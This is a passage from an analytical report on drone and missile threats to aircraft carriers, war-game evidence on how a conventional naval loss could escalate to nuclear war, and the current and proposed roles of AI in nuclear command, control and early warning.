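- ΔB (delta B) is the number of defending ships put out of action.

The top of the fraction is therefore the number of weapons that arrive minus the number the defenders can stop. Suppose a carrier group has six ships that can each stop eight drones at once, 48 in total. If eight launchers send six well-aimed drones each, 48 arrive and none gets through. If ten launchers send six each, 60 arrive, a quarter more, and 12 get through. The defence is *saturated* once it is stopping as many drones as it can, and every extra drone is then an extra hit.

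The damage from the 12 hits depends on b₁. By Cowden's rule, 12 Shahed-sized warheads would put one destroyer out of action, but a carrier would take 28. Twelve anti-ship missiles with 500-pound warheads could put four or five destroyers out of action.

The model also explains why cheap drones worry navies even though each one is weak. Hughes found that having more units is the most consistently valuable advantage a force can have. If one side has twice as many units, the other can match it only if each of its units is twice as good at striking, defending and absorbing hits.

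The outcome also depends on *magazine depth*, the number of interceptors the ships can fire before they have to reload. If they have 144 and fire two at each drone to be safe, a first wave of 48 drones causes no hits but uses up 96 interceptors. When a second wave of 48 arrives an hour later, the remaining 48 interceptors are enough to stop only 24 drones. The other 24 get through, although the group could have stopped either wave alone. An attacker who understands this will send the cheapest drones first and keep the best weapons for later.

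### What the model leaves out

Interception is never perfect. If each of the group's 48 attempts has a 90% chance of success, about five drones get through in the attack of 48, and about 17 in the attack of 60. The risk of damage therefore rises gradually with the size of the attack instead of starting at a sharp threshold, and some damage becomes likely long before the drones outnumber the group's interception attempts.

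Decoys help the defenders a great deal when the number of missiles is close to the most they can stop. In one of Cowden's examples, six ships face 48 missiles and each can stop six: two with interceptors, two with guns, one with jamming and one with a decoy. Twelve missiles get through. If each ship can lure away one more, six get through and the damage halves. Attackers use decoys too, and a decoy that draws an interceptor uses it up just as a real weapon would, but costs much less.

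The basic equation also has no term for warning time. Iranian drones often drop below 100 feet near their target, and at that height the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are about 40 kilometres away. That still gives the ship more than ten minutes of warning. A ship attacked by a missile at ten times the speed of sound would have less than 20 seconds, according to the South China Morning Post. Radar aircraft can detect low-flying drones much earlier, so an attacker would gain a lot by preventing those aircraft from taking off.

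Finding the enemy first matters even more. Hughes writes that a warship is unassailable if it outranges its enemy, can reliably track everything that approaches, and can do its job from beyond the enemy's range. Simple models like this one can reproduce past battles fairly well when the analyst enters the actual figures. Nobody knows those figures before a battle, and Hughes puts the predictive power of any model, however detailed, at nil.

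### Two famous simulated defeats

In July 2002 the US military ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of a fictional country resembling Iraq or Iran. To keep his messages from being intercepted, he sent them by courier and used lanterns to signal to aircraft. He then attacked an American carrier group in the Persian Gulf with missiles from commercial ships and from aircraft that kept radio silence. The group lost 19 ships, including the carrier, within ten minutes, according to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

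The organisers ruled that the attack would not have worked in reality and "refloated" all but four of the ships. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, declassified in part in 2024, Van Riper (2002) says that the ruling had little to do with realism. He quotes the reason given for keeping the losses so low, which was to let the American side continue. The war game expert Micah Zenko gave Jones a practical reason for continuing. About a fifth of the forces were holding live exercises at American bases, which could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet.

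Van Riper's report also addresses an objection based on a software fault, which had prevented one type of American interceptor from hitting missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer reanalyzed the results without any hits from those missiles, and only one more ship survived, the cruiser Antietam. But the exercise gave the attacker a large advantage by starting the fleet inside the Gulf, within easy reach. Van Riper had wanted to attack it on the way in and was not allowed to. The exercise, which involved no drone swarm or AI, is good evidence that a surprise salvo in confined waters can overwhelm a fleet, at least in a simulation.

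The second simulation was a computer war game run by a team led by Cao Hongsong at the North University of China, which published the results in May 2023. In it, 24 hypersonic missiles attacked USS Gerald R. Ford and five escorts near an island in the South China Sea. The team ran the game 20 times and concluded that the group could be "destroyed with certainty", according to Chen's *Chinese scientists war-game hypersonic strike on US carrier group*. Straight Arrow News' *China sinks largest US Navy vessel and carrier group in war game* reports that an average of 5.6 of the six ships were lost.

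The certainty comes largely from the team's assumptions. Asia Times reports that the team assumed the two types of missile hit 80 and 90 per cent of the time, and that one or two hits sink a carrier. In the second wave, four of the more reliable missiles target the Ford. If each has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, these assumptions alone give a 99.6 per cent probability of at least two hits. The defenders also use up all 264 of their interceptors on the first eight missiles, a strangely wasteful 33 for each. On the other hand, the team made its own side's job harder by assuming that it had no satellites to find the ships.

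Carriers have not fared much better in Western war games. Asia Times also cites a CSIS game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States and Japan lost two carriers even in the most optimistic case. These games are weak evidence of what drones alone could do, because a large missile arrives faster and carries far more explosive than a drone.

### The Red Sea and the price of defence

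The best-documented case of warships under repeated drone attack is the Red Sea campaign. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing drones and missiles over the Red Sea in October 2023. On 19 October the American destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over about ten hours. That is an average of about two an hour, so the attack tested the crew's stamina more than the ship's ability to handle many targets at once.

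An attack on 9 January 2024 was more concentrated. US Central Command counted 18 drones and three missiles. Four destroyers, one of them British, and fighters from the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower shot down all 21. Three weeks later a missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it.

All this used a lot of ammunition. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, then commander of the US Navy's surface forces, said that its ships had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors in 15 months, along with 20 of other types and 160 shells from their main guns. An SM-2 costs about $2 million and an SM-6 about $4 million, while estimates for a Shahed-type drone mostly range from $20,000 to $50,000. At those prices, the SM-2s and SM-6s alone cost over half a billion dollars.

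Any captain would spend $2 million to protect a $13 billion ship, however bad this *cost exchange* looks for the defender. The harder limit is how many interceptors exist and how quickly factories can replace them. FPRI accepts that cheaper interceptors are part of the answer but argues that the problem is much larger than cost. In its account of April 2024, the American services had trouble sharing tracking data, and a longer war would have exposed how slowly factories make new interceptors.

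Russia's attacks on Ukraine show what a bigger attacker can do to a defence over time. According to CSIS, the average large Russian wave grew from about 100 drones and missiles in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, and the gap between such waves fell from about a month to eight days. The share of Shaheds that hit something rose from under 10 per cent to nearly 20. On 9 July 2025 Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles in one night, about 35 times as many weapons as the Houthis fired on 9 January 2024 and nearly three times the number of interceptors that the Chinese team assigned to the Ford's whole group. However, Russia was firing at cities, which don't move as a carrier does.

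### What happened to the Abraham Lincoln

Iran fired at American carriers in 2026, but the two governments disagree about whether it hit any. Early on, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit the Lincoln. The Pentagon replied that the missiles had not even come close, according to myportal.gr's *Χτύπημα στο αεροπλανοφόρο USS Abraham Lincoln, αναφέρουν τα ιρανικά μέσα*.

Iran then claimed a second strike. Deccan Herald's *Iran's IRGC claims 'precision' strike on nuclear-capable aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln* (2026) reported on 13 March that, according to Iranian officials, missiles and drones had struck the ship about 340 kilometres from Iran's maritime borders. The US military denied this. Iranian state media added that the carrier and its escorts had fled at high speed and were by then more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the ship did withdraw, that alone would not show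 that it was damaged, because moving out of range is a normal way to protect a carrier. A withdrawal would still have helped Iran somewhat, because aircraft that have to fly further can do less.

The American and Iranian accounts of 5 September have more in common. Naval Today's *Iran targets two US Navy warships with ballistic missiles* (2026) reports that Central Command confirmed an attack by several ballistic missiles on a carrier and a destroyer, which it did not name, and said that no Americans were harmed. The Revolutionary Guards said that both ships were damaged and withdrew. The two statements, as reported, do not quite contradict each other, because a ship can be damaged without anyone being hurt. The United States responded by attacking three Iranian oil tankers.

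The Lincoln returned in October with silhouettes of drones and ships painted on its superstructure, which Altman and Ellis-Jones (2026), in *USS Abraham Lincoln Comes Home*, describe as a picture of the whole strike group's part in the war. Lenta.ru's *Авианосец Abraham Lincoln уничтожил 103 беспилотника и потопил 34 корабля* (2026) repeats a count of 103 drones and 34 ships. Johnsen (2026) points out in *Full av krigsmerker* that the symbols do not match the official American tally. The symbols also do not show how many of the drones were heading for the carrier or how many came at once, so they are not enough to judge how close the defences came to saturation.

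### Sinking the Peleliu

On 17 July 2026, sea drones helped to sink the former USS Peleliu off Hawaii during RIMPAC, the world's largest naval exercise. The Peleliu, an amphibious assault ship retired in 2015, looked like a small aircraft carrier and displaced nearly 40,000 tons. U.S. Pacific Fleet's *U.S., partner nations conduct SINKEX during RIMPAC 26* (2026) describes how forces of several countries sank it.

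The drones arrived after missiles had already hit the ship. According to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026), two of them sailed past the missile holes and exploded at the waterline, but Cosentino (2026), in *USVs and missiles take center stage at RIMPAC 2026 SINKEX*, says that one drone struck and a second filmed it. Naval News also calls the drones "Navy-piloted", while Cosentino says that the one that struck was fully autonomous and ran on software from the American company Anduril.

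Cosentino lists other hits on the Peleliu, including Harpoon missiles from a Japanese destroyer and a Spanish frigate, two weapons from an American submarine, and missiles from two helicopters. He concludes that the drone probably contributed significantly, but that the pictures don't show whether it sank the ship by itself. The drone was less than five metres long and could carry 450 kilograms, several times the weight of a Shahed's warhead, though only part of that load was warhead. It also exploded where water could pour in. If drones ever sink a carrier, they are therefore more likely to be sea drones than flying ones.

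The exercise provides very little evidence about whether the drone could get through a defence, because the Peleliu was an undefended, empty hulk without escorts or guns. It also had no crew to fight fires and pump out water, so it would have sunk more easily than a manned ship in the same condition. The drone's ability to strike a large hull is *tested*.

### How to read the record

Carriers may be much tougher than the warnings suggest. The Houthis and Iran have fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at American naval forces over three years without a confirmed hit on a carrier. Iran knew roughly where the Lincoln was, had strong reasons to hit it, and had one of the world's largest drone arsenals. People have also declared carriers obsolete many times, and navies have kept finding ways to protect them.

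The other reading is that the Red Sea shows only that a good defence can beat a weak attack, because no first-rank navy has yet tried to overwhelm a carrier with a swarm. The Houthis have no satellites of their own for tracking ships, and the largest of their attacks described here involved 21 weapons. China has far better means of finding a carrier, large numbers of anti-ship missiles and the world's largest commercial drone industry.

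The second reading is more convincing for a war between great powers, but it is mainly an argument about missiles. China would have little reason to send drones alone against a carrier when it could use them to exhaust the defenders' ammunition and then fire missiles with much larger warheads. Such an attack would not need a swarm in the strict sense, because planners could time the waves in advance, as Russia's do. AI's main task would be to find the carrier and tell it from its escorts and decoys. For a country like Iran, the first reading fits the evidence better, at least in open water.

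The full scenario, in which a drone swarm overwhelms a defended carrier, is *simulated only*, and the two best-known simulations used missiles. Long-range attack drones are already *fielded*, and so are attack sea drones like those the United States sent into Bandar Abbas. Coordination among hundreds of drones, which a true swarm attack on a carrier would need, is still *proposed*.

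## How a conventional attack could become a nuclear crisis

If an enemy sank an American carrier, starting a nuclear war would still take several more decisions. One government would have to retaliate in a way the other found intolerable, and one of them would then have to prefer a nuclear strike to every alternative. It might do so because it was losing the war, mistook a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one, or feared losing its nuclear weapons before it could fire them.

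### Retaliation for a great loss

Many Americans would want to retaliate. During Joe Biden's presidency, the polling organisation NORC asked 2,000 members of the public and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on an American aircraft carrier off the coast of an allied country. Even if the attack killed nobody, 51% supported strikes on Chinese naval and air forces. Support rose to 57% if it killed 250 sailors. Only 36% of the public considered revenge a very important reason, and supporters of a strike cared more about America's reputation.

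*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans about using nuclear weapons. In the mock news story in the paper's supplement, Iranian jets sink the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and kill 2,403 sailors, as many Americans as died at Pearl Harbor. A ground war follows, which the United States will probably win. Respondents chose between continuing the ground war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would end the war sooner and, in most versions, prevent all further American deaths. The versions differed in how many troops would otherwise die and in whether the bomb would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

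When the story included no forecast of American deaths, about one respondent in seven chose the bomb. With 100 expected deaths, more than one in five did. With 40,000, half chose the bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 36% chose the one that would kill 2 million. Outrage at the original attack therefore explains only a small part of the support, and the prospect of saving soldiers who were still alive made much more difference.

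The result also depended on respondents' views and the options they were given. Slovic and colleagues scored how punitive respondents' views were, for example on the death penalty, and more than 40% of the most punitive would have used the bomb to save 100 soldiers. Some respondents were at first offered only the bomb that would kill 2 million people. When the researchers added the smaller bomb, overall support for a nuclear strike rose, apparently because 100,000 deaths seemed acceptable by comparison.

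Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, an earlier study with a similar scenario, found even more support. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion in which 20,000 Americans might die. This may be partly because it is easier to approve of a strike than to choose it oneself.

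Neither experiment provides much evidence about a war with China, because the respondents were not presidents and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American president who used a nuclear weapon against China would risk a nuclear attack on American cities.

### What players did when they were losing

The best evidence on a war between nuclear powers comes from 15 war games that CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran. Mark Cancian and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Confronting Armageddon*. Each game began with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The 85 players, who included senior officers, scholars and former officials, acted as American, Japanese and Chinese theatre commanders. Each turn represented three and a half days, and probability tables determined the results of the fighting.

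Players could recommend nuclear strikes but not order them. The organisers played the political leaders and approved every request, though they had not told the players they would. The games therefore show when commanders might ask for nuclear weapons, but not how often a real leader would approve their use.

In each of these games, the American side had at least one aircraft carrier sunk or critically damaged in the first week, and in 9 of the 15 it lost a second. Most American teams fought on. Two were so shocked by their early losses that they believed they were losing the war, although the organisers thought they would recover. One accepted a Chinese enclave on Taiwan after a week. The other fired more than a thousand nuclear warheads at China's nuclear forces, which would have killed at least 10 million people almost immediately. China retaliated with its surviving missiles, killing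 several million Americans, and the American team then conceded an enclave as well.

That game comes closest to showing how a sunk carrier could lead to nuclear war. The team acted because it had misjudged how the war was going, not out of revenge.

Chinese teams were the first to make nuclear attacks in seven games, not counting high-altitude explosions intended to damage electronics, and each time their invasion was failing. By the third to fifth week, they had lost so many landing ships that they could no longer supply the troops ashore, and players feared that a mass surrender could bring down the Communist Party. Mark Cancian and colleagues call using nuclear weapons at that point "gambling for resurrection". It worked in two of the seven games, in that the American team gave way and let China keep an enclave. In three, the Americans attacked Chinese cities, or military targets inside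 them, and the exchange that followed killed hundreds of millions of people.

Only one Chinese team used nuclear weapons against ships at sea. It fired 48 to cover every place where a carrier and another group of ships might have moved. The other teams saw little need for them because their conventional missiles were already sinking American ships.

On this evidence, drones that destroyed China's invasion fleet would be more likely to cause a nuclear crisis than drones that sank an American carrier. Chinese leaders might not be sure that their government would survive defeat over Taiwan, whereas the United States would survive it, even though losing a carrier would be terrible.

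Other exercises produced different results on how strong the pressure to use nuclear weapons would be. The Center for a New American Security ran two for *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), and the pressure was low in both, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*. Even so, the Chinese players were willing to consider limited nuclear use, because they did not expect a nuclear reply. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* reports "compelling pressures" to use nuclear weapons. But its designers wrote the scenario to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into the war, so the exercise can't show whether a war would turn nuclear.

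### Entanglement

A country might also use nuclear weapons because it has misread a conventional attack. This risk comes from entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces share bases, sensors, satellites or missiles. Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the best-known version of this argument (Acton, 2018).

American early-warning satellites are his main example. They can detect a nuclear missile on its way to Washington, but they also detect conventional missiles and help American defences to shoot them down. If China was losing a conventional war because of this, it might attack the satellites. American commanders would then lose their first warning of a nuclear strike, and they couldn't be sure whether China had attacked the satellites to get its conventional missiles through or to prepare for a nuclear strike. In 2018 the United States said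 publicly that it might consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its warning systems.

Acton describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use:

- *Crisis instability*: the country that has lost its satellites fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate, so it considers firing first.
- *Misinterpreted warning*: it still trusts its weapons to survive, but takes the attack as a sign that the enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons.
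- *Damage-limitation window*: it had planned to reduce its own losses in a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles early. Without the sensors this requires, it may soon be too late to try.

Missiles can be entangled too. China's DF-26 can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and an American pilot attacking a launcher would have trouble telling which it held. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton says China would see the accidental destruction of its nuclear weapons as "extremely escalatory". Ground-based early-warning radars also appear vulnerable to precise conventional weapons and perhaps to cyberattack, according to Acton, Li and Zhao (2018). Russia Matters' *Entanglement* argues that politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger because they assume any escalation would be deliberate.

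The war games run by CSIS and MIT offer some evidence against Acton's argument. In two games, American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines also sank submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In another, they destroyed nuclear warheads while attacking conventional rockets. One American team set out to use conventional weapons against all the Chinese nuclear forces it could reach, and also struck leadership targets. None of these attacks made a Chinese team seriously consider using nuclear weapons, because each team concluded it could still retaliate.

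This is evidence against the view that a stray hit on a nuclear weapon would be enough to start a nuclear war. But the Chinese team had a board showing how many missiles it had and how many were ready to fire. A real leader might have to work that out with damaged radars and broken communications, which is the situation Acton's argument is about. The losses were also modest, and only about a quarter of the players on the Chinese side were experts on China.

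### Ukraine's attack on the bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force with remotely piloted drones. Its security service had smuggled them into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks. The cabin roofs opened near Russian air bases and the drones took off. They hit aircraft at Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and at Olenya in the Arctic, and also attacked two bases closer to Moscow. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed.

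The bombers were an entangled target. The Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 can carry nuclear weapons, but Ukraine attacked them because Russia was using them to fire conventional missiles at it. Russia's published doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond.

Russia answered with conventional weapons. Donald Trump said Vladimir Putin had told him by telephone on 4 June that Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5 June, Russia fired more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine, and its defence ministry called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had been carrying out large raids for months, so the retaliation looked much like its earlier attacks. There was no public sign that Russia had put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

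A year earlier, in May 2024, Ukraine carried out an attack even closer to Acton's example. Its drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons then either.

Both attacks show that a nuclear power can lose part of its nuclear forces or its warning system and stay calm. Russia had good reason to stay calm, because most of its long-range warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed the raid with a nuclear strike. If the United States had sent the same drones while its missile submarines were at sea, Russian officers would have had far more reason to fear a nuclear strike.

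### The fear of losing the weapons

Use-or-lose pressure is the temptation to fire nuclear weapons because an enemy may be about to destroy them. Silos can't move, so countries that worry about losing their missiles put some of them on trucks and submarines. This protects the missiles only as long as the enemy can't find them, and AI could make them easier to find.

A missile truck is hard to track because it can move between satellite passes. If a truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres one hour after a satellite passes. If another satellite passes after five minutes, the circle covers less than 80 square kilometres. Radar satellites can take pictures through cloud and at night, but a large group of them would produce far more pictures than people could examine in time. Software that recognises launchers could examine them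 instead. At sea, similar software could search recordings from underwater microphones for the faint sound of a submarine, though the ocean is noisy and a submarine can be almost anywhere in it.

John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers constant AI tracking of nuclear forces especially destabilising. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* quotes his warning that it could make countries doubt their ability to retaliate and so increase the incentive to strike first. This doubt can be dangerous even if the tracking doesn't work. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) makes the same point about cyberattacks on nuclear forces, and adds that a country could mistake spying on its networks for an attack on them.

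American policy gives other countries a specific reason to fear for their missiles. "Left of launch" means stopping a missile before it takes off, using methods such as cyberattacks, sabotage and air or missile strikes on launchers. The name comes from a timeline, where events before the launch are to its left. The New Republic traces the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy. It says the approach worked against North Korean missile tests under President Obama, though ordinary engineering problems could also explain many of the failed tests.

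The general in charge of Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, has said that "left-of-launch" attacks, which target missiles before they are fired, will be a core part of it. That role is still a proposal, and Russia and China have jointly objected. Even if American planners have North Korea in mind, satellites that can find North Korean launchers can also look for Chinese ones.

Software that predicts attacks would make mistakes too. The New Republic reports that a system from Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were right. The predictions covered many subjects, but a government that struck first because of a wrong prediction of an attack could start the war it was trying to prevent. Better tracking can also calm a crisis. Rhombus says it helped ease one between India and Pakistan by showing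 that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

### Why some missiles would survive

A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, because one surviving missile can destroy a city. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even if the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each missile, the chance that at least one survives is about 63%.

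The defender can also make the task harder by building tunnels, putting out decoys that the attacker has to treat as real, or adding more missiles. Matthew Cancian, who worked on wargames with CSIS and MIT, reports in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that two American teams in the games launched large nuclear strikes against China's nuclear forces. Both times, enough mobile missiles survived for China to destroy several American cities and get a favourable settlement.

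The arithmetic's weak point is that it treats each missile separately. If the attacker broke into the network that tells the crews where to drive, it might find all the trucks at once. Matthew Cancian thinks a disarming strike is infeasible except in this case.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*, a blog post by pimpale, is less reassuring. It argues that most mobile missiles are parked in their garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea, then shoot down whatever survived. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles. The post gives each a 55% chance of success, so they would stop about 24 warheads if each fired at a different one. It argues that AI could make research and production cheap enough for a country to add thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space, perhaps in the 2030s.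 AI might design such a system sooner, but somebody would still have to build and launch it, so the complete disarming strike is at most *proposed*.

A government that expects some of its missiles to survive has little reason to fire first, since that would bring on the destruction it fears, and waiting might avoid it. Use-or-lose pressure is more likely to make frightened governments prepare their forces to fire more quickly. In the CSIS and MIT games, most Chinese teams fitted more warheads to their missiles, which worried the Americans. Governments might also send launchers out on the roads, allow commanders to fire without fresh orders, or plan to launch on warning. Such steps protect the missiles but leave less time to discover a mistake.

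### Wars that stayed conventional

One objection to all three paths is that enemies have attacked nuclear-armed states many times since 1945, sometimes with great success, and none of those states has replied with a nuclear weapon. Chinese troops drove American forces out of North Korea in 1950. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it probably already had nuclear weapons. Argentina sank two British destroyers and two frigates in 1982. Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022 and occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, although India denied hitting a suspected storage site in the Kirana Hills.

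Britain and Russia both lost important warships and kept fighting with conventional weapons. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the carrier scenario, in which a country loses a famous ship and uses nuclear weapons in anger.

The record is weaker evidence about a long war between the United States and China. None of these cases involved two major nuclear powers sinking each other's fleets, and in none did a nuclear-armed country lose a large part of its arsenal. There are also few cases. If 20 were comparable and each carried a 14% risk of nuclear use, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them led to it. The record therefore rules out nuclear use as the normal response, but it doesn't rule out a risk of one in ten.

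The cases also differ in how much the losing side had at stake. Matthew Cancian writes that Russia seemed on the verge of using nuclear weapons in October 2022. It had lost the *Moskva* six months earlier, but by October its army was suffering dramatic defeats on land.

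## Where AI enters nuclear command

In a crisis, leaders depend on their nuclear command system to learn what is happening and what they can do. There is no public evidence that any country lets a machine-learning system decide on a nuclear launch. But simpler software has helped detect attacks since the 1950s, and the United States is exploring newer AI for several steps that precede the decision.

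Much of the American nuclear command system is old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, counts more than 200 programmes in the system and finds that much of the equipment could not support modern AI. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) puts the cost of modernising the system at $154 billion over ten years. Newer equipment will make AI easier to add, so the government has to decide now where to allow it.

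### Detecting an attack and judging whether it is real

Automation that helps people detect a launch is *fielded* and has a long history. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) begins its account with SAGE, an American air defence network of the 1950s whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. Later warning radars filtered out clutter automatically, and from the 1970s satellites detected the infrared signature of a missile's plume.

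Machine learning might draw finer distinctions. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with similar methods. Neither account describes such software in use at a warning centre, so in that role it is still *proposed*. It might mistakenly discard the signal of a real missile or keep a false alarm. In either case, officers later in the process would see a clear result instead of the ambiguous signal that might have made them doubt it.

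The next job is to combine reports from satellites, radars and several command centres. The United States already does this with fixed-rule software, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "classic AI", so this use is also *fielded*. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a more ambitious system, still *proposed*, that would add other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Warning officers trust an alarm more when a different kind of sensor confirms it. But if the same learned model processed both the satellite and radar data, one flaw could make the same nonexistent missile appear in both, and the officers would mistake this for confirmation.

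People still judge whether an attack is real. Agahi points out that software may be good at detecting a launch but bad at telling whether it is a threat, because that depends on politics and other world events. A language model could search the latest intelligence and summarise it within seconds. This use is *proposed*, and the workshop could not establish whether the United States was considering it. The most likely mistake is a small change of wording, such as turning "two analysts suspect" into "intelligence indicates", which would hide the analysts' doubt from the president's advisers.

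### Options and war plans

An American president chooses from options that planners have mostly prepared in advance. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that AI could recommend options during a war, for example by identifying targets that other weapons had already destroyed. Hays imagines something like a very fast war game that would predict the enemy's reaction to each American move. Both ideas are proposals. A wrong prediction could move a dangerous option to the top of the list. Software could also leave an option out, and a president with a few minutes to decide might not think to ask for it.

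The military already uses some AI in the planning behind those options. In June 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, and General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, said that their staffs increasingly used AI to plan routes and manage equipment. Reed's examples in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) included forecasting how weather and rough seas would delay a movement. AI for logistics is therefore *fielded* in the command that runs American nuclear forces. Nothing in the interview suggests that AI picks nuclear targets, which remains *proposed*. If planning software puts a missile base in the wrong place, the error may stay hidden for months until somebody carries out the plan.

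The New Republic found job advertisements in which Lockheed Martin sought an engineer at Strategic Command's headquarters to bring AI into the nuclear deterrence mission, and General Dynamics sought one to make command and control less complex. The advertisements show what the contractors hope to build, but they are not evidence that any of it works or is in service.

### Orders, networks and weapons

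A president's order goes out as a coded message, and the crews who receive it check that it is authentic. The United States has several backup routes for these messages, including aircraft. One *proposed* use of AI is to find a working route faster after jamming or an explosion has cut the usual one. Hays warns that such software might accidentally bypass somebody who should take part in the decision. Authority would then shift to whoever was still connected, although nobody had chosen to transfer it.

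Ordinary security software protects networks by looking for known signs of an attack. AI could also notice unfamiliar ones and respond faster than a person. Network security may be the part of nuclear command where newer AI is furthest along. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that work on it was continuing but did not say what was in service, so its readiness is uncertain. If the AI mistakenly cut off a working communications link during a crisis, commanders might think an enemy attack had caused the sudden silence.

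The last technical safeguard on most American nuclear weapons is an electronic lock that opens only with an authenticated code. Hays thinks AI could help check codes and spot tampering, but he notes that designers made the locks to slow people down, whereas engineers usually tune AI for speed. Vaddi said no American nuclear delivery system can currently choose and attack targets on its own. Using AI to release weapons is at most *proposed*. A mistake at this stage would be the hardest to correct, since nobody can recall a missile after launch.

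Much of the AI in a nuclear force would not be part of this chain. Another Federation of American Scientists report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), also covers AI for maintenance, training and simulations of how warheads age. Participants in the meeting behind the report thought research might be one of the less risky uses, but saw extreme risks in using AI to advise on decisions.

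### What is known country by country

The United States has said the most about AI in nuclear command. Its official position since 2022 has been that a person will stay in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that a senior defence official said in February 2026 that no policy under consideration would hand the decision to AI. Correll promised in June to be "very deliberate" about technology for nuclear forces. By August he was also saying that the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly, including in command and control, would gain a "possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

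Sources disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Klare writes that AI is entering every aspect of nuclear command, but Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Federation's workshop, held a few months before Shanahan's article appeared, concluded that AI was already in some of these systems.

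This disagreement is partly about what counts as AI. The workshop included rule-based software, while Shanahan seems to mean newer kinds. Klare's claim is harder to defend on either definition. He relies on unclassified sources and describes what AI *will* do, such as generating possible responses to an attack. Hays reports that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical points of nuclear decision-making. Scharre and Depp's description fits the public evidence best, although they can't rule out secret programmes.

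In a 2022 United Nations paper, Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI. In November 2024, China agreed with the United States that people should control such decisions, in a statement that Vaddi calls much simpler than the American one. None of these statements identifies the software these countries use.

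By the count in the Federation's 2025 report, Russia is the only one of the five long-recognised nuclear powers that has not made a similar statement. Its Soviet-era Perimeter system relies on technology much older than today's AI. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk that American officials also worried about accidental use of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian underwater drone.

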